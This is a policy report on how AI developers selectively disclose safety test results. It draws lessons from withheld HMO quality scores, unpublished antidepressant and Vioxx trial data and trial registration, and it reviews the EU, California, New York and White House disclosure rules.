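The closest parallel to safety reporting comes from American health maintenance organisations, which are insurers that also arrange their members' care. In the late 1990s, one of these organisations could submit its quality scores to the national accrediting body, refuse to make them public and remain eligible for accreditation. The scores covered measures such as the share of eligible women who had had a mammogram in the past two years.

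McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed the plans from year to year. Of the 329 that published scores in 1997, 161 (49%) had stopped by 1998, and 67 (23%) of the 292 that published in 1998 had stopped by 1999. From 1997 to 1998, the odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for plans in the lowest third for quality as for those in the highest third. From 1998 to 1999, they were 5.7 times as high, though the margin of error on that figure runs from 2.7 to 17.7.

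The cost of collecting the data can't explain most of this, because just over half of the plans that stopped publishing still collected their scores and submitted them privately. McCormick and colleagues had no direct evidence of executives' reasons, but thought the most likely reason was that many plans feared, or knew, that they would score badly again.

The researchers couldn't see the withheld scores, so they used each plan's score from the previous year. They argue that this probably understates the link, since a low-scoring plan that had improved would be more likely to keep publishing. They also counted a plan as still publishing if it released even one score, so they would have missed a plan that hid only its worst results, as model A's developer did in the five-test example.

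When bad health plans stop publishing their results, the published average can rise while the quality of care stays the same or falls. The average of AI developers' published safety results could improve from one year to the next for the same reason.

### How much should silence change a reader's mind?

Suppose half of 200 models are unsafe, and developers report results for 90% of the safe models and 40% of the unsafe ones. That leaves 10 safe models and 60 unsafe ones without a reported result, so a model without one has a 60 in 70 chance of being unsafe, or about 86%. Before noticing the developer's silence, a reader would have put that chance at 50%.

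Now suppose that developers of safe models report results only 60% of the time. That leaves 40 safe models and still 60 unsafe ones without reported results, so a model without reported results has a 60% chance of being unsafe. The chance has changed because of how often developers of safe models report, even though developers of unsafe models behave the same way in both cases.

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

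$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{safe})}$$

The last fraction measures how informative silence is. It is 6 in the first case (60% divided by 10%) and 1.5 in the second (60% divided by 40%). The starting odds also matter. If only one model in ten were unsafe, a fraction of 6 would raise the chance that a silent model is unsafe from 10% to 40%, so it would still probably be safe.

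Nobody has measured this fraction for AI developers, but the health plans give some idea of its possible size. Depending on the quality measure, plans in the lowest third were 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to stop publishing as those in the highest third in the first period, and 2.2 to 7.0 times as likely in the second. For a plan equally likely to be in either group, stopping would raise the chance that it was in the lowest third from 50% to 62–73% in the first period and 69–88% in the second. Readers would then have good reason to suspect that the plan was in the lowest third, but they would be far from the certainty that unravelling predicts.

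Readers can infer less from a developer's silence when most developers are silent. The chance that a model with no reported result is unsafe can't exceed the share of all models that are unsafe divided by the share with no reported result. In Stanford HAI's table of shared safety benchmarks, 92% of the results were missing. If half of all models were unsafe and 92% had no reported result on a given test, a missing result would raise the chance that a model is unsafe from 50% to only about 54%, even if every unsafe model's result were missing.

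Silence can even be mildly reassuring. If developers generally reserve human trials for their most capable models, as Anthropic did when it skipped them for Claude Sonnet 5, they might report results for only 30% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that a model was dangerous would then lower that estimate to 46% if its developer reported no results.

### How the AI Safety Index handles silence

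Organisations that rate developers have to decide how to treat silence. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects public documents and sends each company a 35-question survey on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. Seven outside experts then assign the grades.

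Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named all four, so their silence attracted at least a little publicity. Five companies also answered the survey for the previous edition, and the institute called that response "a win for transparency" in Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

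Other ratings treat silence differently:

| Rating | What a silent developer gets |
|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues' social-impact survey | 0 out of 3 on that topic |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | no credit for that indicator |
| AI Agent Index | "None" if the researchers could confirm it, otherwise "None found" |
| Stanford HAI's benchmark table | a blank |
| AI Safety Index | whatever the reviewers decide |

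Answering the survey is one of ten indicators in the AI Safety Index's information-sharing area, but the indicators have no fixed weights. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, this one would be worth at most about 0.07 points on an overall scale that runs to 4.3. Not answering can lower a company's score by more than that, because reviewers then have less evidence for the other indicators.

All five companies that answered got higher overall scores than the four that didn't, though the narrowest gap was only 0.01 (0.88 for Z.ai, which answered, and 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud, which didn't). Silence may have lowered the grades, or companies with weak safety practices may have seen little benefit in answering. The two explanations are hard to separate. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh the first time it didn't answer since the original edition, but reviewers also criticised it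 for gaps in its testing and for reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, and its reviewers disagreed about how to handle this. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reported cases of whistleblower retaliation. All three companies got an F for governance.

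The index sometimes records a reason for a company's silence. It notes whether companies have submitted reports under a voluntary G7 scheme, and marks the three Chinese companies' missing reports "not based in G7 nation". That reason does not apply to Meta, xAI and Mistral, which also have no reports. The institute leaves out some subjects on which companies rarely disclose anything, such as how much they invest in protecting their models from theft.

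### Should silence score zero?

The best argument for giving a silent developer the lowest score is that the alternatives reward withholding results. If a rating averages only the published results, model A's developer improves its score by leaving out the two bad ones. Scoring each missing result as zero removes that advantage. It also builds Milgrom's extreme scepticism into the rating, which could help readers who aren't suspicious enough on their own, like the receivers in the experiment.

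Without some penalty for silence, a frank company can also look worse than a secretive one. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. For xAI and Mistral, the same entry reads "No information found". OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then fairly recommended that OpenAI assess such risks earlier, while the companies that didn't disclose their timing avoided that criticism.

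The case against scoring silence as zero is that the score poorly reflects how dangerous a model is. A developer that published a terrible result would outrank one that had published nothing, even if the second developer's model were much safer. Developers would also get a zero if they couldn't afford a test or if their evaluator declined to give a verdict. The institute itself suggests that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because they operate under a different regulatory system. A rating that rewards disclosure may also reward unchecked claims, since the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

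The example based on Dye's model shows how the two aims conflict. If a rating assigned every silent model the worst possible rate, 30%, all 90 tested developers would publish, including the 30 that would otherwise have hidden their results. Only the 30 untested models would remain silent, and the rating would list them at 30% although their true average is 15%. A customer who believed those figures would avoid some of the safer models.

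Grading openness separately from safety can preserve most of the incentive to disclose while avoiding most of the confusion between missing evidence and bad practice. The AI Safety Index does this in part. It has a separate area for information sharing, but missing information also lowers grades in other areas. A reader who sees Mistral's F for governance can't tell how much of the grade reflects bad practice and how much reflects a lack of published evidence.

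## What did medicine learn from unreported trial results?

Reviewers who grade AI companies have to guess what a company is withholding when it reports nothing, and they seldom find out whether they guessed right. But medical researchers have several times obtained a fuller record of a set of clinical trials and compared it with what journals published, so they know roughly how much was missing and what it would have shown.

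### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must specify each trial's methods and primary outcome (the main result used to judge the trial) in advance. Later it submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. This makes it hard for the company to hide a disappointing trial from the FDA, even if it never publishes the trial in a journal.

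In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants. For the eight older drugs, they worked from paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

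| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 (51%) to be positive. Eleven articles presented a trial as positive when the FDA had not, and in each of those trials the drug had failed on its primary outcome. Two of the articles gave that result less prominence than a more favourable one, and nine left it out. This is selective outcome reporting, in which researchers publish some of the outcomes they measured and omit others because of the results.

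Turner and colleagues also measured how well the drugs worked, as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so the journals exaggerated the effect by about a third. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone average 0.37. Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the journals reported the other 51 accounts for about 0.04.

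The unpublished trials averaged 0.15, compared with 0.37 for the published ones. The difference of 0.22 is the $\delta$ of a pattern-mixture model, which an analyst normally has to guess. The unpublished trials included 27% of the patients, so the average for the full data is 0.37 − 0.27 × 0.22 = 0.31.

Missing results were evidence that a trial had been unsuccessful. Companies and journals left 61% of the unsuccessful trials unpublished and 3% of the successful ones, so an unsuccessful trial was about 23 times as likely to be missing. For the health plans that stopped publishing quality scores, the equivalent ratio was between 1.6 and 7.0. But doctors could hardly have used this evidence because, without a list of the trials, they didn't know which ones were missing.

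Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. AI developers publish their own system cards, so journal rejection can't explain results missing from those.

The gaps also distorted comparisons between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials left unpublished ranged from 0% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. Even for fluoxetine, the FDA data gave an effect 10% smaller than the published one. For nefazodone it was 41% smaller, so a doctor who compared the two drugs using journal articles would have overrated nefazodone relative to fluoxetine.

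That doctor would not have detected the missing trials with a standard check, which plots each trial's result against its size. Small trials with poor results are assumed to be the easiest to leave out, and their absence should make the plot lopsided, but the plots of the published antidepressant trials did not look lopsided.

Fourteen years later, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. They also accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs on the follow-up's slightly different count. Journals never published six of the other eight. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article, which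 reached a positive result by pooling them and handling dropouts differently.

The journals exaggerated the effect by 0.05, down from 0.10, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Reporting had improved, though journals still treated good and bad results differently.

### Outcomes that vanish from published trials

The FDA's files cover drugs that companies want to sell. To study other trials, An-Wen Chan and colleagues (2004) went to ethics committees in Denmark, which must approve a trial's written plan, or protocol, before researchers can enrol anyone. They compared the protocols of 102 trials with the articles later published about them. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

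On average, a trial's articles incompletely reported 50% of its measures of benefit and 65% of its measures of harm. Among measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant outcomes, meaning differences that chance alone would rarely produce, as for other outcomes. Among measures of harm, they were 4.7 times as high. Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes out. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although the protocols or articles showed otherwise. An evaluator who surveys AI companies about their unpublished tests should probably expect some wrong answers, which may be honest mistakes because people forget what they measured.

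*Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* gathered studies of this kind and found that 40–62% of trials had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome. Such studies are hard to do, and when Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013) updated the review, they found only two that had followed a group of trials from approval to the published outcomes.

Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which combine all the trials of a treatment, and a missing outcome can distort those as well. In 2010, Jamie Kirkham and colleagues examined 283 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews. They usually had no trial protocols, so they read the trial reports for signs that researchers had measured an outcome and not reported it, and they contacted some of the researchers. If a report gives deaths from heart disease but not total deaths, the omission is fairly obvious,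 because anyone who recorded the cause of each death must have known the total.

More than half of the reviews (157) did not have full data on their main outcome from all eligible trials, according to a summary in *Assessment of outcome reporting bias in studies included in Campbell systematic reviews*. Kirkham and colleagues then adjusted the results with a forerunner of the Copas correction. Of 42 combined results that had been statistically significant, 8 no longer were, and 11 had overstated the effect by at least 20%. These adjustments depend on the researchers' judgement of which outcomes were suspicious, so they are weaker evidence than a regulator's file. But reviewers can use the method without anyone's permission, and Kirkham, Altman and colleagues (2018) explained how to do so in *Outcome reporting bias in trials*.

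### Side effects

A drug company has much more reason to publicise a drug's benefits than its side effects. Side effects are therefore the closest parallel to AI safety results, and journals have reported side effects less well than benefits.

*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of published and unpublished evidence on adverse events. These are harmful events during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. The most useful comparisons matched two versions of the same trial, such as a journal article and the company's full report. Typically, 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. Counting events from the published versions alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%.

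Articles are much shorter than company reports, so lack of space accounts for some of the discrepancies. Many of the studies Golder and colleagues reviewed couldn't explain them. But the articles also omitted serious events, from 2% of them in one comparison to all of them in another. In 18 of 24 comparisons of particular harms, such as deaths or suicides, the unpublished version contained more cases, while the published version contained more in only three.

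Missing events changed the conclusions less often than these numbers suggest. Golder and colleagues found 20 analyses that had combined trials both with and without the unpublished data. Adding the data usually made the estimate of risk more precise but seldom changed its direction. Three increases in risk became statistically significant, and one lost significance. If an article leaves out the same proportion of headaches for the drug and for the placebo, the ratio between the two stays the same. Similarly, an omission that makes two AI models look better by the same amount doesn't change their order. Many harms are also so rare that the estimates were already imprecise. Golder and colleagues warn that 20 analyses out of thousands are too few to be reassuring. They add that their own review may suffer from publication bias, since a researcher who finds a large discrepancy is more likely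 to publish it.

How completely researchers report harms seems to depend a good deal on the format of the report. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared 202 trials with results both in a journal and on the US government's public trial register. The register gave a full count of serious adverse events for each treatment group in 99% of cases, compared with 63% for the articles. Some articles listed only the side effects that differed significantly between the groups. Researchers post results to the register through a form with a section for serious events, which is harder to leave blank than it is to omit a paragraph from an article.

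The best-known omission involves Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold as easier on the stomach than older drugs. In the VIGOR trial, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The article gave heart-attack rates of 0.4% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen, which correspond to 17 and 4 cases. It attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. It left out three more heart attacks among the patients on Vioxx, which would have brought the count to 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

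Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo. In December 2005, the journal's editors published an "expression of concern" about the VIGOR article. They wrote that at least two of its authors had known about the three heart attacks months before publication. The authors replied that the three cases fell after a cut-off date set in advance.

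A cut-off date can be a good reason for leaving out later results, since it doesn't depend on who falls ill afterwards. But in the Vioxx trial, researchers kept counting stomach problems, where Vioxx did better, for about a month after they stopped counting heart attacks. An AI developer could similarly test a model's usefulness up to the day of release but its safety only up to an earlier snapshot.

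The omission made the danger look smaller but didn't hide it, because the article still showed a fourfold difference. The FDA also had the full count and put it online in early 2001, but that was of limited use if doctors read only the journal.

### Did registration help?

If researchers have to announce a trial before it starts, outsiders can notice if they never report its results. The United States opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients, and the rule took effect in 2005. Turner and colleagues note in their follow-up that registrations rose by 73% in five months. In 2007, Congress made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and devices and required researchers to post results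 as well.

The follow-up contains some evidence that registration helps get trials published. It gives a registry number for 22 of its 30 trials, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form. Of the eight trials without a number, six never appeared. However, five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the difference could reflect one company's habits. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement since 2008, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

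*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

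Nearly all large trials from this institute reach a journal, so unpublished trials can't explain the change. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period could measure many things and then present the most successful one as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

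Around the same time, however, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a few explanations, such as a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, but they say they can't show that registration was the cause. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so they can't separate the effect of registration from that of the date.

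The timing also weakens the case somewhat. By their table, 18 of the 25 later trials had funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them probably registered partway through. Registering late could still have stopped researchers from changing the main outcome at the end, but they would not have announced their plan before enrolling the first patient.

Registration also helps only if somebody compares the article with the registered plan. For six weeks in late 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (*COMPare*, 2019) did this for every trial in five leading medical journals. They looked for outcome switching, in which researchers report a different main outcome from the one they named before the study, and for other undeclared changes. Researchers may change an outcome for good reasons, so the team counted a change as correct if the article disclosed it.

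Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy that needed correcting. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that weren't identified as new. The 87% includes discrepancies in minor outcomes as well as serious ones, and the team didn't judge whether any of them changed a trial's conclusion. Thirteen of the 67 trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome.

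Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 it received, after an average of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the trials broke, but some editors disagreed with or misunderstood them. The *New England Journal* told the team that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, and a system card with dozens of tests could easily take longer.

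### A deadline with few penalties

The 2007 law gives researchers a year from a trial's completion to post results, with some exceptions, and it took full effect only for trials due from January 2018. DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked the first 4,209 trials to fall due. About 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had posted results by the time of the study. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial researchers, so the profit motive doesn't explain every gap.

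The FDA (2026) announced in April that no results had been submitted for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law. In March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The two counts suggest that the share without results has fallen from about 36% to 30%, but they may not cover the same kinds of trial. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA didn't say what period its figure covers.

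Results for successful drugs are also late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day if a researcher doesn't fix a violation within 30 days of a formal notice, but the FDA rarely sends formal notices. By April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed the same eight formal notices in July and no fines. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

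Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, found that the FDA's few notices were highly successful in getting researchers to comply. The group petitioned the agency to send more warnings and impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but declined to commit to fines. A company deciding whether to post an awkward result therefore faces little risk of a penalty, though it may get bad publicity.

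Much of that publicity comes from outside the government. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists overdue trials and their sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. It exists because the FDA doesn't publicly track who complies. The institute can do this without the FDA's help because the register already contains each trial's sponsor and completion date.

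European law assigns the supervision of each trial to one national agency, so campaigners know where to complain. In June 2026, a letter posted by the French group Formindep (2026) reminded France's regulator that 25 of the trials it supervised should have had results on the EU's register by November 2025.

The FDA lets companies sell some drugs on the promise that they will finish research on safety or effectiveness. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report, describes research that found companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published most of the results. Two months later, Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many of these studies behind schedule or overdue. Both findings can be true, because a study can be finished years late. AI developers may also complete the tests they promise to run after a release, but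 late results don't help people who used the model before the results came out.

### What carries over to AI tests

Four of medicine's tools would be just as useful for AI. A dated plan lets readers see when a developer or researcher has changed the test or how it is scored. Such a plan has already worked in at least one AI study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, where it showed that an earlier version had used the wrong scoring method. A list of every test a developer started would show whether a missing result was withheld or never existed.

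In April 2025, Google said its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but without a public deadline, nobody could say exactly when it became overdue. If AI reports had public deadlines, an outside group could track late ones as the Oxford group tracks late trials. Such a group wouldn't need a regulator's help to start, because the release dates of public models are already known.

The studies in medicine also needed something to compare the published results with, and AI researchers have much less to work with:

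| Study | Where it found the missing results | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | the regulator's files | none that is complete |
| Chan and colleagues | protocols held by ethics committees | a developer's internal test plans, if it has any |
| Kirkham and colleagues | clues in the trial reports | a system card that mentions a test but gives no score |
| Golder and colleagues | full company reports | unredacted reports, such as the one METR read |
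| Goldacre and colleagues | public registers | the few AI studies that researchers register in advance |

AI models also change much faster than drugs. The Vioxx sold in 2004 was the same substance that Merck had tested in VIGOR, so even late results applied to the product on sale. OpenAI launched two more GPT-6 models less than three weeks after it published the system card for GPT-6 Astra. With a one-year deadline, results would often arrive when few people still used the model. A developer could also avoid following an inconvenient plan by releasing a slightly different model under a new name, unless the plan also covered later versions.

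Pre-registration, a dated public record of what will be tested and how, is easier to abuse in AI testing than in medicine. A company can't secretly treat 400 patients and then register the trial as new, because hospitals, ethics committees and the patients would know. An AI developer can run many automated tests cheaply and in private. It could run ten tests, register the five that its model passed, run those again and publish every result. Its record would look perfect, with a dated plan and no missing results. Pre-registration is therefore convincing only if the developer couldn't have known the results beforehand, for example because an outsider holds the test questions.

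Outsiders can also repeat many AI safety tests more easily than drug trials. Repeating an unpublished antidepressant trial to find out what it had shown was impractical because it would have taken years and hundreds of patients. If a developer leaves a jailbreak test out of its system card, an academic can often run it on the released model within days. Outsiders have more difficulty repeating tests that need a version of the model without safeguards, and they can't test models that a company uses only internally.

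Uplift trials are an exception, because they resemble medical trials in nearly every respect, and medicine's rules would fit them with few changes. They are so slow and expensive that a developer couldn't easily run several and publish only the best, and outsiders are unlikely to repeat one to replace unpublished results. They also involve human participants, so an ethics committee will normally have a copy of the plan.

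The biggest difference between medicine and AI is that no regulator holds a complete file on AI safety tests. The FDA gets companies' raw data because it can refuse to approve their drugs. Without the FDA's files, Turner and colleagues could not have shown that only 51% of antidepressant trials were positive, when 94% of those published in journals appeared to be. An outsider who suspects an AI developer of selective reporting mostly has to work from clues, as Kirkham and colleagues did. One such clue is a test that appears in one model's system card and is missing from the next.

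## What must developers disclose today?

Unlike drug companies, AI developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a product. But European and Californian rules now require the largest developers to report some of their safety work, and a New York law will require this too from January 2027. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House.

### The EU's code of practice

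Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign it must show compliance by other means. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

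*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess each model for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They choose the tests, but these must be at least state of the art and try to bring out everything the model can do. Signatories must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model already shown to be safe, or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

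The results go into a Model Report. The law firm BCLP explains that a signatory must send this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before putting the model on the market. The report must contain every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how the company ran and scored each test. It must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the company can't pick only the most flattering answers. It must also describe what access outside evaluators had, or justify having none. The company may remove material from the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it.

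The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results. It doesn't have to list the tests or explain each omission, so the AI Office could have a bad score on file that is missing from the published summary.

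The AI Office can start enforcing the rules in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to the legal society SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents or access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses. Refusing the AI Office is therefore much riskier for a developer than refusing an academic, although the public might not hear about either refusal.

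### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the European figure. Most of its reporting duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

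According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), each large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 therefore doesn't require developers to report on any of the seven social impacts that Reuel and colleagues counted, such as bias and privacy.

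A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. In the report, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report. A company covered by the law that did the same with a new frontier model today would be breaking the law as well as a promise.

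It is less clear how much detail a summary needs. Suppose the five tests in the earlier example had been part of a catastrophic-risk assessment. If model A's developer published the three good results and left out the two bad ones, it would be hard to call that a summary of the results. But the developer might comply by giving no figures and writing that the model stayed below the company's risk threshold. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Leaving out the worst scores could make a summary misleading, though a developer could answer that it honestly thought those tests were unreliable.

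The law has a better rule for redactions. A developer may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years.

This rule covers only material that the developer removed from a document, so complying is easier for a developer that discloses less. A developer that blacks out a bad jailbreak score has to explain the gap, but it would have nothing to explain if it had never mentioned the test.

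SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so they give officials some information about unreleased models but don't add to the public record.

The California Legislature, in its own analysis of the bill, also lists stronger protection for staff who report AI safety violations.

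The penalty for a large developer that breaks these rules is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be about $600 million.

### New York from January 2027

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely follows SB 53 in many respects. Like SB 53, it applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish a framework and report on new models, and may redact for reasons similar to SB 53's.

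Some of the differences are in enforcement. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's act, and may accept federal rules in place of the state's own for incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make rules as broad. If that power is broad enough, the department could require developers to list the tests they planned and explain each missing result, though the act does not oblige the department to do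 so.

### The White House Accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. It is two pages long. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

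- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories gave no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the White House published on 3 December. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting.

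Stan points out that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its auditor might not report until several more models have come out.

The Accord doesn't require companies to publish any test results or audit findings. An auditor who found that a company had skipped an important test, or had refused an outside group's request for access, might tell only the board. The roadmap is the only item on the December list that companies have promised to announce.

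Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the safety commitments by major AI developers, which President Trump called "morally binding". A company that breaks these commitments may get bad publicity, but outsiders can check very little of what the commitments cover.

The government's own testing is hardly more open. An executive order of 2 June set up a separate voluntary review process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for these reviews.

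### Can Washington override the states?

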